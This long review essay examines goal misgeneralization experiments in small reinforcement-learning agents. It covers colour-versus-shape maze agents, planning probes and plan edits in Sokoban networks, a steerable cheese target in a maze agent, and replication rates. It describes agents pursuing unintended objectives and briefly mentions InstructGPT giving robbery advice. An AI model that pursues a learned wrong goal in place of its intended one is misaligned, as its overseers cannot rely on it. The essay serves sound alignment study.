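There is another possibility that doesn't involve shape. Networks of this kind combine the three channels in weighted sums, so imagine an agent that goes to whichever object has the higher score

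$$s=w_R R+w_G G+w_B B$$

where $R$, $G$ and $B$ are the object's channel values and the $w$ terms are learned weights. The training goal scores $255(w_R+w_G)$. Every pair of weights that adds up to 1 gives the yellow line the same score of 255, so training on yellow lines can't distinguish between them. These pairs behave very differently in the tests:

| Red weight, green weight | Yellow gem | Red line | Green line | Gem or red line? | Gem or green line? |
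|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 255 | 0 | 255 | Gem | Tie |
| 1, 0 | 255 | 255 | 0 | Tie | Gem |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 255 | 127.5 | 127.5 | Gem | Gem |
| −0.5, 1.5 | 255 | −127.5 | 382.5 | Gem | Green line |

The agent in the last row has no notion of shape, yet it prefers the green line to the gem. It has learned to look for green and avoid red, and a green line fits that rule better than the yellow line it trained on. An observer would say it had switched from colour to shape. A real network is far more complicated than this, but it can learn weights with opposite signs just as easily.

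Testing a line against a gem of exactly the same colour would separate the two explanations. The two objects would have equal scores whatever the weights, so a preference for the line would have to come from its shape. The paper's main text doesn't report a result for that pair.

### Taking the backgrounds away

The channel explanation leaves one result from the first 100 agents unexplained. If some learned to use red and others green, the tests with red and green lines should have given similar results, but far more agents preferred the green line to the gem than preferred the red line to the gem.

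Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that the backgrounds were the cause. The game draws the maze over one of nine textures, whose colours are unevenly spread across the three channels. For example, a yellow line would differ from a hypothetical background pixel with the values (200, 120, 60) by 55 in the red channel and 135 in the green, so the green channel would give the network a clearer signal. If such pixels are common, more agents will learn to use green, and more will overlook red lines.

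They tested whether the background textures caused the imbalance between red and green by training 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds. The results with red and green lines became much more alike. When the agents were offered a red line and a green line together, roughly equal numbers preferred each, and many had no strong preference, as one would expect if they had learned from both channels. The difference between red and green also disappeared on grey backgrounds, where every line is visible in every channel. The textures are therefore a good explanation for the imbalance. They came with the Procgen game, and nobody chose them with colour and shape in mind.

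Blue lines still disrupted agents on black backgrounds, where more agents lost competence. An agent that ignored the blue channel would have walked to the gem as usual, so the blue lines must have affected these agents somehow.

The main statistical test of the channel explanation used the agents trained on black backgrounds. An agent that relies on the green channel should prefer a green line to a red one, and also a yellow gem to a red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek used a regression to predict each agent's second preference from its first. The first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56), a looser fit than they had expected.

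Even this may overstate the support for the channel explanation, because both tests involve a red line. If some agents avoided red lines for any reason, such as a resemblance to a wall, they would score high on both measures and produce a correlation. A more demanding test would be to predict agents' choices between a gem and a red line from their choices between a gem and a green line, since under the channel explanation agents drawn to one line should overlook the other.

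Individual agents also broke the pattern. Agent-8894 preferred the green line to the red line, and the red line to the yellow gem. An agent that relied only on green would have preferred the gem to the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that Agent-8894 had learned to prefer the line's shape and, less strongly, the colour green.

According to the paper's abstract, the behaviour arises because agents detect the goal through a particular channel. The evidence better supports the claim in its conclusion that *part* of the behaviour comes from the way computers encode colour.

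### A result the channels did not predict

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. They expected no goal misgeneralization, because a red line appears in only one colour channel and every agent had to learn from it. But when given a choice between a yellow line and a red gem, about half the agents pursued each. The researchers couldn't explain this and left it for future research.

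The weighted sum suggests an explanation, though nobody seems to have tested it. The training goal now scores $255w_R$, which fixes the red weight but not the green weight, because the goal contains no green. With the red weight at 1, the red gem scores 255 and the yellow line scores $255(1+w_G)$. An agent with a slightly positive green weight will therefore take the yellow line, and one with a slightly negative green weight will take the gem. If training does little to move the green weight, the seed would still decide each agent's choice by setting that weight's random starting value, and the agents would split roughly in half.

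Some other observations fit this idea. When these agents chose between a red line and a green or blue one, they took the red line more than 80% of the time. That is more often than a full preference for red would produce, so they were probably avoiding the other line, as negative weights would make them do. Another of these agents, Agent-1983, competently pursued a blue line over a green one, although it had never been rewarded for anything blue. However, the walls and the mouse also have colours, and training would have adjusted the weights to deal with those.

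### Rare agents

To look for outliers, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 more agents to reach a white line on a black background. White has the maximum value in all three colour channels, so there are more ways to learn the task. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 levels per pair.

Agent-439 was the only one of the 512 agents that competently preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Agent-2875 did worse than random movement when both lines had a single-channel colour, but was strongly drawn to purple lines. Agent-9510 became much less competent when the maze contained two white lines, each identical to its training goal. Agent-56 and Agent-3824 didn't prefer white lines to yellow ones, so they had apparently learned to ignore blue.

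Agent-6406's colour preferences are almost certainly noise. It slightly preferred cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan, but all three preferences were close to even, and searching hundreds of agents for anything odd will always turn up something. Agent-439's preference is much harder to dismiss because it was strong over 1,000 levels. However, one case in 512 gives only a rough estimate of how often such agents occur, since it is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90.

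Ramanauskas and Şimşek ask whether a large AI model could be an outlier of this kind, since nobody can afford to train such a model hundreds of times to check. They admit that real images rarely contain pure colours, and that a 5×5 maze may be too simple for agents to learn anything meaningful about shape. One reviewer suggested that the paper might be a "microscopic examination of something irrelevant". Ramanauskas agreed but wanted to see more work like it.

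### When features of the level decide

Several of the first 100 agents took the red line and the gem about equally often. This could mean that an agent is indifferent between them, or that something else in the picture reliably leads it to take the gem in about half the levels and the line in the rest.

Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023) investigated this possibility in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*. In explicit goal conditioning, an input specifies which goal the agent should pursue. The researchers trained agents in a simple environment where such an input could specify some goals but not others. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and the researchers often couldn't explain why an agent chose one over another. They proposed that subtle features of the environment act like the missing instruction, and looked for features that trigger each goal.

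This was a short workshop paper; accepted reports were limited to four pages, according to the workshop's website, NeurIPS's *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Its claim is better treated as a hypothesis than as an established finding, particularly as Dorn and colleagues describe many of the choices as inexplicable. An experimenter could easily test it in the colour and shape maze by keeping the walls and objects the same, changing only the background texture, and seeing whether an apparently indifferent agent switches objects. If it did, an average over 1,000 levels would partly reflect how often each texture appeared.

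### Crosses, rings and diamonds

Brown and Young wanted to predict an agent's preferences from its training history, not to repeat the experiment with the yellow line. Colour and shape were convenient features to vary. Their training goals came in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). The tests added green and two more shapes, making 24 objects and 276 possible pairs.

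The researchers trained 298 agents. They first trained one agent on each of the 12 possible goals, then trained copies of these agents on a second goal, which gave 96 more. The other 190 came from training sequences in which some mazes also contained a distractor, an object that gave no reward.

Their first question was whether an agent's choices were coherent, meaning that one ranking of the objects could account for them. They used Elo scores, which chess organizations use to rank players. Each object gets a score $V$, and the probability that the agent takes object A over object B is

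$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(V_A-V_B)/400}}$$

so a lead of 200 points means a 76% chance. For each agent, they estimated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Leaving out near-ties, the scores picked the object that the agent chose more often in 89.73% of pairs. This is unrelated to the 89% in the original experiment, which is how often one agent took a gem. It means that the agents had fairly stable rankings, although training had never required them to choose between such objects.

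Brown and Young compared features by averaging the scores of all objects with a given colour or shape. They call a feature salient if agents trained on it tend to pursue other objects that share it. Shapes were generally more salient than colours, with crosses the most salient feature and black the least. They point out that earlier research had found a similar bias towards shape in convolutional networks, so a reader could have found a plausible explanation whether the agents favoured colour or shape.

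The agent trained on a red diamond was an exception to the average. It strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds, while the agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects. If Brown and Young had used only diamonds, they might have reached the same conclusion as the original experiment.

They also fitted a model in which training raises the value of each feature at its own rate. The fitted strengths were 8.9 for cross, 6.1 for both ring and plus, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamond and 1.6 for black. So three of the training shapes are stronger than every colour, but diamond is weaker than blue and red.

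Including black among the three training colours probably exaggerates the advantage of shape, because the maze walls are also black. An agent trained on a black goal can't find it by colour alone and has to use shape.

The averaging also slightly favours shape. The 24 test objects come in four colours and six shapes, so there are four crosses but six red objects. For an agent trained on a red cross, the training goal makes up a quarter of the average for crosses but only a sixth of the average for red objects. If the agent valued both features equally, at $v$ points each, crosses would average $1.25v$ above unrelated objects and red objects about $1.17v$. This difference is too small to explain the crosses' lead, but it could matter for close comparisons.

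Training history also changes these preferences. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still valued blue objects and diamonds after the second stage. When the two goals share a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grows stronger and limits how much it comes to value new ones. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red more than before, and valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Swapping the order of such goals can change the final preferences significantly. But over the whole dataset, a model that ignored order predicted choices almost as well as the full model.

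Brown and Young trained each agent with a single seed, which is the study's greatest weakness. They argue that their many combinations of goals serve a similar purpose to multiple seeds. This is partly convincing, since a lucky seed in one agent would have little effect on an average over hundreds. But their comparison of salience used only the 12 agents trained on one goal without distractors, so the average for crosses comes from three agents. The 96 two-stage agents without distractors are copies of the same 12 with further training, so a quirk in one original agent could pass to all eight of its copies.

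### Why the answers might differ

The three environments differ in almost everything that could affect a preference for colour or shape.

| Detail | Original (2022) | Simplified maze (2023) | Crosses and rings (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze size | 3×3 to 25×25 | 5×5, no dead ends | 8×8 |
| Agent's picture | 64×64 pixels | 64×64 pixels | 128×128 pixels |
| Width of a square | 2–3 pixels in the largest mazes | About 13 pixels | 16 pixels |
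| Background | Textures | Textures, black or grey | Black walls, lighter floor |
| Training goal | Yellow line | Yellow, red or white line | 12 combinations of colour and shape |
| Network | Residual convolutional network (IMPALA) | IMPALA | Plain network with three convolutional layers |
| Training | 200 million steps | 10 million steps for the first 100 agents | 3 million steps per stage |
| Seeds | Several | 100 or 512 per training condition | One per agent |
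| Main answer | Colour | Depends on the test colour and the seed | Shape, on average |

Object size can explain part of the original result, since agents can't follow a shape that covers one pixel. It can't explain the whole result, because most agents in the simplified maze also took the gem rather than the red line when the shapes were easy to see.

The choice of shapes is a more plausible explanation for the apparent conflict. The two earlier experiments trained agents on a single line, while the later one found that salience varied more than twofold between crosses and diamonds. Nobody has measured how salient a line is by comparison. If lines are closer to diamonds than to crosses, the results may not conflict.

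The floor could matter as much as the objects, because a lighter floor makes it easier for an agent to follow shape. The floor in Brown and Young's mazes must be lighter than black, since black goals would be invisible on a black floor. Suppose it is white, with a value of 255 in every channel. A red cross is then dark in the green and blue channels, and a blue cross is dark in the red and green channels. The two look identical in the green channel, so an agent that learned to find the red cross there would follow the shape to a blue cross. On a black floor, the two crosses have no visible channel in common, and an agent trained to find one could easily miss the other.

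The network and the training settings are harder to assess. Brown and Young used a different PPO library and a learning rate a fifth of the original, and they added a penalty for every move. Any of these could affect which feature a network learns first.

No published study seems to have isolated the cause. The floor colour would be a good first thing to test, because an experimenter can change it without changing the network or the objects. One could train agents on a red cross with many seeds, half on a black floor and half on a white one, and then give each agent a choice between a red ring and a blue cross. If the agents trained on black took the ring and those trained on white took the cross, background colour would explain much of the disagreement. If both groups made the same choice, the next step would be to add the yellow line to Brown and Young's mazes.

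## Claims that small agents plan or hold an inner objective

The experiments so far use where an agent goes as evidence of its goal. It is harder to tell whether the network contains a goal and uses it to choose actions. A mouse that runs to an empty corner might represent the corner internally and work out a route there, or it might just have a habit of moving up and right, and its path could be the same either way.

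A claim about an inner objective requires evidence that something in the network represents the goal, and that changing this representation changes the agent's actions to match. Mesa-optimization also requires the network to search among possible plans, which Langosco and colleagues don't claim to have demonstrated. An estimate of value inside the network isn't enough evidence of an inner objective, since their CoinRun agent ran past the wall to which its critic assigned the highest value.

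### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues' test of whether a path $\tau$ fits an agent with a goal or a device with fixed responses comes from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*. Each explanation is a mixture, meaning a weighted average over many candidates:

$$p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R}p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\mathrm{agt}}(R),\qquad p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d}p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\mathrm{dev}}(d)$$

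Here $R$ is a candidate reward and $d$ a candidate device. The weights $\eta$ are priors, which express how plausible each candidate is before anyone looks at the path. If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\mathrm{agent}\mid\tau)=\frac{p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau)+p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau)}$$

Langosco and colleagues compared agent and device explanations of paths through a 20×20 grid. Each candidate reward gives 1 point for reaching one particular square, and every square gets the same prior weight. The agent explanation assumes that the agent makes the best move towards that square with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and some other move otherwise, and it averages over all values of $\varepsilon$. The device explanation assumes that each move depends only on the last move and the type of cell in front. A script generated four types of path,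 so the test involved no trained network.

| Path | How the script made it | $-\log p_{\mathrm{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\mathrm{dev}}$ | $P(\mathrm{agent})$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Shortest route to a fixed goal | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | Shortest route to the old goal after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | Up to 50 random moves, but if it meets a memorized route, it follows it | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
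| Robust | Shortest route to the goal, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

A lower number in the middle columns means a better explanation. The numbers use natural logarithms, so the gap of 15.9 for goal misgeneralization means the path is about 8 million times more probable under the agent explanation. The two explanations are much closer for the capability failure, with odds of about 14 to 1 in favour of a device, because neither fits random moves well. Orseau and colleagues got a similar result for 100 random steps, with a probability of 0.92 for a device.

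In another test, the measure classified a path that turned whenever it met a wall as almost certainly a device. It would probably classify the wall-following decision tree in DistShift the same way.

The measure uses only behavior. Suppose a programmer fills a table with one arrow per square, each pointing along the shortest route to the old goal. Following the arrows involves no planning, but it produces exactly the misgeneralizing paths above, which score 0.9999. The device mixture doesn't include this table because its devices have no access to their position in the grid. Orseau and colleagues accept this kind of result. Their example is AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description would have to list the network's weights, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot.

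### How the prior changes the verdict

Orseau and colleagues drew a path that heads for a magenta balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to a green one. The device explanation has a negative log probability of 64.5, where lower is better. If the prior lets agents switch goals along the way, the agent explanation scores 30.3 and is strongly favored. If each agent must keep one goal throughout, the agent explanation scores 92.1 for the same path, and the device explanation is favored.

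Langosco and colleagues left out goal switching. The omission is harmless for paths to a single square, but it would matter in the keys and chests game, where a sensible player alternates between keys and chests. An observer that considered only single objects as goals might wrongly classify that player as a device rather than an agent.

A prior can also favor agents too much. Orseau and colleagues discuss a version that penalizes devices for computing time but doesn't penalize agents for the computation needed to find their best moves. They warn that if every device can also be described as an agent, everything may look like one. To compensate, they suggest lowering a goal's weight from $2^{-\ell}$ to $2^{-2\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length of the goal's description. That may be a reasonable correction, but we can't tell from the path alone whether it is the right size.

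The calculation is impractical in larger environments. One can list every square in the grid and compute the best route to each, but CoinRun has no obvious list of candidate goals, and the best actions for any one goal are unknown. Langosco and colleagues mention that one could train a new agent on each candidate reward and see what paths it takes, but they consider this intractable. Their training runs took about 30 GPU hours each, so even 400 candidates, one per square of the small grid, would take about 12,000 GPU hours.

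### Reading a plan from a Sokoban agent

Because behavior can't settle the question, several researchers have looked inside networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into the wrong corner is stuck for good. Guez and colleagues reported in 2019 that a network called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) played Sokoban well, and solved more levels when they made it stand still for a few steps first. This improvement resembles thinking ahead, but it is still only behavioral evidence.

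*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a three-layer DRC that runs three times per move. Each run is called a tick. Each layer's cell state stores 32 numbers for every square of the 8×8 board and carries over to the next move. After training for 250 million steps with the IMPALA algorithm, the agent solved 97.3% of unseen levels.

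They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a network's internal numbers as input. One probe predicted whether a box would later leave a given square, and in which direction. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter the square. When drawn on the board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

Bush and colleagues scored the probes with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed and false predictions. The box probe, given the 32 numbers for one square in the second layer, scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for each direction. A baseline probe of the same kind, trained on the raw board, scored 0 for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth. That baseline is very weak because the contents of one square don't show where a box will go. When both probes received a 3×3 patch, the baseline rose to about 0.41 and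 the box probe reached about 0.93.

### Editing the plan

A probe can find information that the network never uses. To test for this, Bush and colleagues changed the cell state while the agent played. They built levels with a short and a long route, and the agent normally took the short one. On every square of the short route, they added the probe's vector for "never". At the start of the long route, they added the vector for the direction they wanted. They counted an edit as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used random vectors of similar length.

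| Edit | Layer | Probe vectors (%) | Random vectors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route | 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 |
| Agent's route | 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 |
| Agent's route | 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route | 1 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| Box's route | 2 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| Box's route | 3 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random vectors, used as a control, often worked too. For the agent's route in layer 3, the five sets of random vectors averaged 27.8% success with a standard deviation of 38 points, so at least one set must have succeeded in more than half of the levels. Disturbing the short route may be enough to push the agent onto the only other one. When Bush and colleagues left the short route alone and edited only the long one, success fell, especially for the agent's route. Success in these levels therefore depends partly on how well an edit blocks a route, not just on how well it installs a plan.

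They also built levels that the agent never solved unaided, because it immediately pushed a box into the entrance of a corridor it needed to enter. Some edits made the agent push the box aside and finish the level. This is harder to explain as mere disruption, though in layer 2, editing the box's direction worked no better than the random-vector control.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own three-layer, three-tick DRC and ran a stricter test. They used difficult levels from a standard collection, edited a single square and checked whether the next move from that square followed the edit. Box edits worked in 49.3% of cases, or 82.5% if a box counted as steerable when any of three alternative directions worked. Edits to the agent's own direction worked in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% by the looser count.

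The agent's represented route thus seems to control its behavior almost completely in one study and hardly at all in the other. The levels, the number of edited squares, the editing formula and the definition of success all differ, so each result could be right for its own setup. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that their edits may sometimes fail because the neighbouring squares still contain the old plan. Both studies support the claim that the represented box routes influence what the agent does, but the broader claim that the agent follows whatever route researchers write into it doesn't hold across both setups.

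### Details that could produce the findings

The DRC's ticks are an obvious possible source of an artifact, because a network that must process the same board three times might appear to refine a plan regardless of what it has learned. Bush and colleagues tested this by training a nine-layer agent with one tick per move and a 24-block residual network with no memory. They could decode box and agent routes from both networks and steer both, though they had to make the edits four times stronger. The finding therefore doesn't require repeated ticks. In the residual network, edits to both kinds of route worked very well in the first layer, although the probes were more accurate in later layers, so the layer where a plan is easiest to decode isn't always where the network uses it.

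*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) repeated the probing on networks that also make a single pass per move. The route decoded from the four-layer agent was more complete at first than the route decoded from the two-layer agent, which caught up over the next few moves. Both agents solved more than 98% of test levels. This extends the probing result to new code and different depths, but the networks still consist of convolutional LSTM layers, so they closely resemble the DRC. The study doesn't seem to include plan editing.

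In the same paper, one-layer agents with the largest computing budget solved 96.2% of levels if they kept their internal state between moves, and 4.6% if they didn't. With 16 layers, agents that didn't keep it did slightly better, solving 93.0% compared with 88.6%. Good Sokoban play is therefore not evidence of any particular way of planning.

Convolution may explain another result that looks like search. Bush and colleagues varied the length of a corridor that the agent had to avoid blocking. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no extra time steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, but three when it was 14. They interpreted this as a search working backwards from the far end. But each layer combines information only from adjacent squares, apart from a shortcut that shares a summary of the whole board. Any calculation that spreads from square to square would take longer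 in a longer corridor, whether or not it compares plans.

Probes might also succeed on an untrained network, since random weights still mix information from across the board and a probe might extract a route from that mixture. The raw-board baseline can't rule this out, because its probe receives only a small patch of the board. None of the three Sokoban studies seems to report a probe on an untrained network. Bush and colleagues probed their agent after every million steps early in training, and accuracy rose. But each probe had to predict what the agent would do at that stage of training, and a barely trained agent's moves may be harder to predict. A cleaner test would run an untrained copy of the network on the boards from the trained agent's games and train a probe on its activations to predict the trained agent's moves.

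The probes also became more accurate as the agent began to benefit from extra thinking time. This is weak evidence of a connection, since many things improve together during training. The edits are better evidence that the agent uses the routes, and the properties of an untrained network can't account for their effects.

Most of Bush and colleagues' results come from one trained agent. Their error bars show variation between five probes fitted to that agent, so they don't measure variation between agents. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a separate DRC, which makes it unlikely that the box routes are specific to one training run. Anokhin and colleagues trained three seeds per design but probed only the one that solved the most levels. This is reasonable for comparing depths, but it doesn't show how often agents learn such routes. Seeds can matter a lot, as they did for agents' preferences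 in the colour and shape maze.

The levels could also exaggerate the benefit of thinking time. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the collection's medium and hard levels consist of levels that earlier DRC agents failed to solve. Since this type of network struggles with them when it acts immediately, pausing may be unusually likely to help. Bush and colleagues' hand-designed corridors avoid this problem, although the 200 levels for each editing test are rotations and reflections of only 25 designs. Taufeeque and colleagues also got their network to solve some much larger puzzles by replacing its final layers with probes. A quirk of the small training levels probably would not carry over to those puzzles.

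The penalty for each step may affect another of their findings. Their agent often walks in circles before a push that it can't undo, and its decoded plan changes 60% faster during these circles than at other times. They conclude that training taught it to gain time, and say that the behavior is not an artifact. When they retrained with a smaller penalty for a "do nothing" action, the agent used that action for more of its circling, but the total amount stayed the same. However, each step loses 0.1 points in their version of Sokoban and 0.01 in Bush and colleagues'. Ten steps of circling therefore cancel out the reward for placing a box in their version, but only a tenth of it in Bush and colleagues'. How often an agent circles could easily depend on this penalty, and neither study seems to test a value closer to the other's.

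### From plans to objectives

The Sokoban researchers disagree about whether the DRC compares plans before choosing one, which requires more than representing a plan. Bush and colleagues say its method resembles a search that runs forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Their evidence that it evaluates plans consists mainly of examples in which a decoded route changes after running into a problem. Taufeeque and colleagues count a process as search only if it generates several plans, predicts how good each one is and selects the best. They looked for a representation of each plan's value but didn't find one. The benefit of thinking time also didn't track how much work a standard search program needed on the same level. They conclude, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search in this sense.

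Some of Bush and colleagues' own examples fit the more cautious view. In five levels, they removed a wall during play, which opened a shorter route for a box. The decoded plan switched to the shorter route in three levels and stayed the same in two. A thorough search should have found the improvement every time. A process that extends and repairs routes might miss it, but so might a search that ran out of time. Five selected examples aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

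Bush and colleagues' method can at least produce negative results. Probes for "the action in $n$ steps" barely beat the baseline, so the agent doesn't seem to store its plan as a simple list of moves. But the choice of what to probe for can become too flexible. In a small version of Pac-Man, they found little sign of the representation they had looked for in Sokoban. After some experimentation, they could decode a version limited to the next 16 moves. They call this result preliminary, and it would be more convincing if the 16-move version also worked on a new agent without further adjustment.

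None of the Sokoban experiments tests whether an agent has learned the wrong objective. Pushing boxes onto targets earns the reward in both training and testing, so the decoded routes lead where the designers wanted. These studies are evidence that small networks can represent plans and act on them, which is only one part of what a misaligned mesa-optimizer would need.

Alex Turner and colleagues came closer to finding a represented goal in 2023. They studied a maze network that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese near the top right corner. The network is convolutional, with no memory and no repeated steps. They identified eleven channels that track the cheese's position, and by changing the activations in these channels, they could partly steer the mouse towards squares that contained no cheese. This meets both requirements for a claim about a represented goal, since the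 network encodes a target and changing the encoded target changes the actions.

Finding a movable target inside the maze agent doesn't show that the network compares routes, and moving the target gave only partial control of the mouse. The network also pursued different goals in different mazes, sometimes heading for the cheese and sometimes for the corner, so it had no single objective that one could read off. The analysis centred on one pretrained network, which is enough to show that a maze agent can contain a movable target. However, the way the target and the corner together influence the mouse's path could well differ in a network trained from another seed, or with the cheese in a larger or smaller region.

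## How often results change on re-examination, and which claims that threatens

Nobody seems to have measured how often results from toy alignment environments change on re-examination. *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, which proposes a team to repeat safety experiments, states that nobody has systematically reviewed and verified the field's empirical papers. A small group has since begun replicating some of them, but its published examples concern language models.

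The closest thing to a measured rate is a count of how many papers mention outside checks, rather than how many results failed them. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, read ten alignment papers and looked for any mention of an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break the main claim. None mentioned one, which gives a 95% interval of 0% to 27.8% for the share that do. This was a pilot with one reader, and the sample covered other kinds of alignment research, such as training from human feedback. The count also misses replications done after a paper was published, so Langosco and colleagues would probably score zero even though other researchers later reran or rebuilt four of their experiments.

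### Five re-examined results

Five results have a second study close enough to compare with the first.

| Claim | What differed the second time | What survived | What did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun agents run to the end of the level and ignore the coin | A newly trained agent, and a script that moves right without looking | Agents mostly head right | "Ignore": the coin has a small effect, as the original paper's own baseline shows |
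| Maze agents go to the corner, not the cheese | New code, walls, input format and PPO settings | The preference for the corner | Nothing so far |
| Agents collect more keys than they can use | New code, with held keys in a separate layer | The excess collecting | Nothing so far, though the new display has no inventory icons to chase |
| Maze agents follow colour, not shape | New artwork, test colours and seeds, and later new shapes and a new network | Most agents take a yellow gem over a red line | The general preference for colour |
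| Sokoban agents follow routes that researchers write into the network | A separately trained agent, harder levels and single-square edits | Edits to box routes influence moves | Reliable control of the agent's own route |

How many of the five results changed depends on how broadly the claims are worded. None changed if each claim covers only what the original researchers saw their agents do. Under the broader wording in the table, the CoinRun, colour and Sokoban results changed.

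Neither count says much about the underlying rate. For three changes out of five, the exact 95% interval runs between the two rates that satisfy

$$P(X\ge 3\mid p_{\mathrm{low}})=0.025,\qquad P(X\le 3\mid p_{\mathrm{high}})=0.025$$

where $X$ is the number of changed results among five. The solutions are about 15% and 95%. For zero out of five, the interval runs from 0% to 52%. It would take around 90 independent re-examinations to estimate a rate near 60% to within ten points either way.

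Even these intervals are too narrow, because the five results are not independent or chosen at random. Four of them come from one 2022 paper, whose Procgen experiments share a network design and PPO settings. Neither of the two Sokoban studies replicates the other.

### Which results get a second look

*Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications* lists five criteria for choosing papers to replicate, one of which is that a paper seems unlikely to replicate or generalize. It also warns that people who go looking for bad papers will come back with a convincing story whether or not the papers are bad. Its author expects most replications to find that everything works, apart from a couple of very minor issues.

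The colour and shape result changed the most, but it also received by far the most scrutiny. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* reports on more than 1,000 trained agents and over 10 million test episodes. If someone tested the corner result as thoroughly, with hundreds of seeds and several kinds of maze, some part of it might change too.

Selection can also inflate the share of results that survive re-examination. The researchers who rebuilt the corner maze and those who retrained the CoinRun agent each wanted to test a fix for goal misgeneralization, so they needed the failure to appear. If it hadn't, they would have had a reason to adjust the environment until it did, or to use a different one. There is no evidence that either group did this, but a replication by someone who didn't need the failure to appear would be more convincing.

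Some failed replications never become public. According to the replication proposal, senior safety researchers have raised concerns, mostly in private, about work that doesn't replicate.

### How much coaxing the examples needed

Failed demonstrations also go unreported. After Rohin Shah and colleagues published their examples of goal misgeneralization, a reader asked how much tweaking the results had taken. Shah answered from memory, warning that some details were probably wrong.

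Two examples came from existing systems, so nothing had to be adjusted to produce them. One was the agent that followed its partner around the coloured spheres. The other was InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but which would still give advice on robbing a grocery store. A third example, in which a language model asked redundant questions while evaluating expressions, worked immediately.

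The apples-and-shields environment took more effort. The researchers set out to show an agent that keeps collecting shields after it has stopped needing them. At first, the agent ran away from the monsters and ignored the shields, so the researchers made the monsters faster than the agent. At another stage, the agent moved almost at random. Shah thought that the apples and shields had probably been too close together for planning a route to be worthwhile, and that the team had spread them out.

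Another example began as a version of the same game in which training never stops. The team couldn't find an algorithm that learned to collect shields, so they removed the shields. In the published version, the agent chops down trees so fast that it wipes them out, though it could have harvested them sustainably.

The team also tried many ideas that never worked well enough to publish. In one, they expected a language model that summarized news to learn that summaries should state real-world facts, and so to make up facts when summarizing an essay that contained none. It sometimes did, but mostly it behaved strangely rather than competently pursuing the wrong goal.

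Adjusting an environment to show a mechanism clearly is legitimate, but we can't use published examples to estimate how often the failure happens, because nobody knows how many attempts the researchers abandoned. In the same discussion, Shah agreed that competent misgeneralization wasn't the default in most situations for the systems of the time, though he didn't expect this to hold for more general and competent ones.

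A detail of the environment can also determine which goal an agent learns. The agent learned to flee when the monsters were slow and to collect shields when they were fast. A claim that agents in this kind of game come to value shields would have to mention the monsters' speed.

### Failure rates in the rest of machine learning

Replication studies of AI papers in general are a weak guide, partly because each study counts something different.

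In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) selected 30 highly cited papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016. They set eight aside because they couldn't get the data or hardware, and spent up to 40 hours on each of the other 22 without contacting the original researchers. They reproduced six papers fully and five partly, failed to reproduce six, and got no result for five. Counting partial reproductions, the success rate was 50%, with an exact 95% interval of 28% to 72%.

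"Fully" is generous, because a paper qualified if every experiment the team finished agreed with the original, and the team finished all the experiments for only three papers. But counting the five papers without a result as failures is harsh, since the team may have run out of time.

Gundersen and colleagues at least partly reproduced six of the seven papers that shared both code and data, compared with five of the fifteen that shared only data. With groups this small, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Sharing code probably helps people get the same numbers, but it doesn't protect against artifacts, because anyone who reran the faulty code from the flag example would replicate its false claim. Gundersen and colleagues acknowledge that code may not implement the method the paper describes.

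Writing new code from the paper's description avoids this. *Position* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026) summarizes an earlier study in which Raff tried to reimplement 255 machine learning papers without consulting the official code. Raff replicated 63.5% of them, meaning that at least 75% of a paper's claims held up. When the original researchers helped, the rate rose to 85%. Many of the failures may therefore reflect missing information, although researchers with sound results may also be more willing to help.

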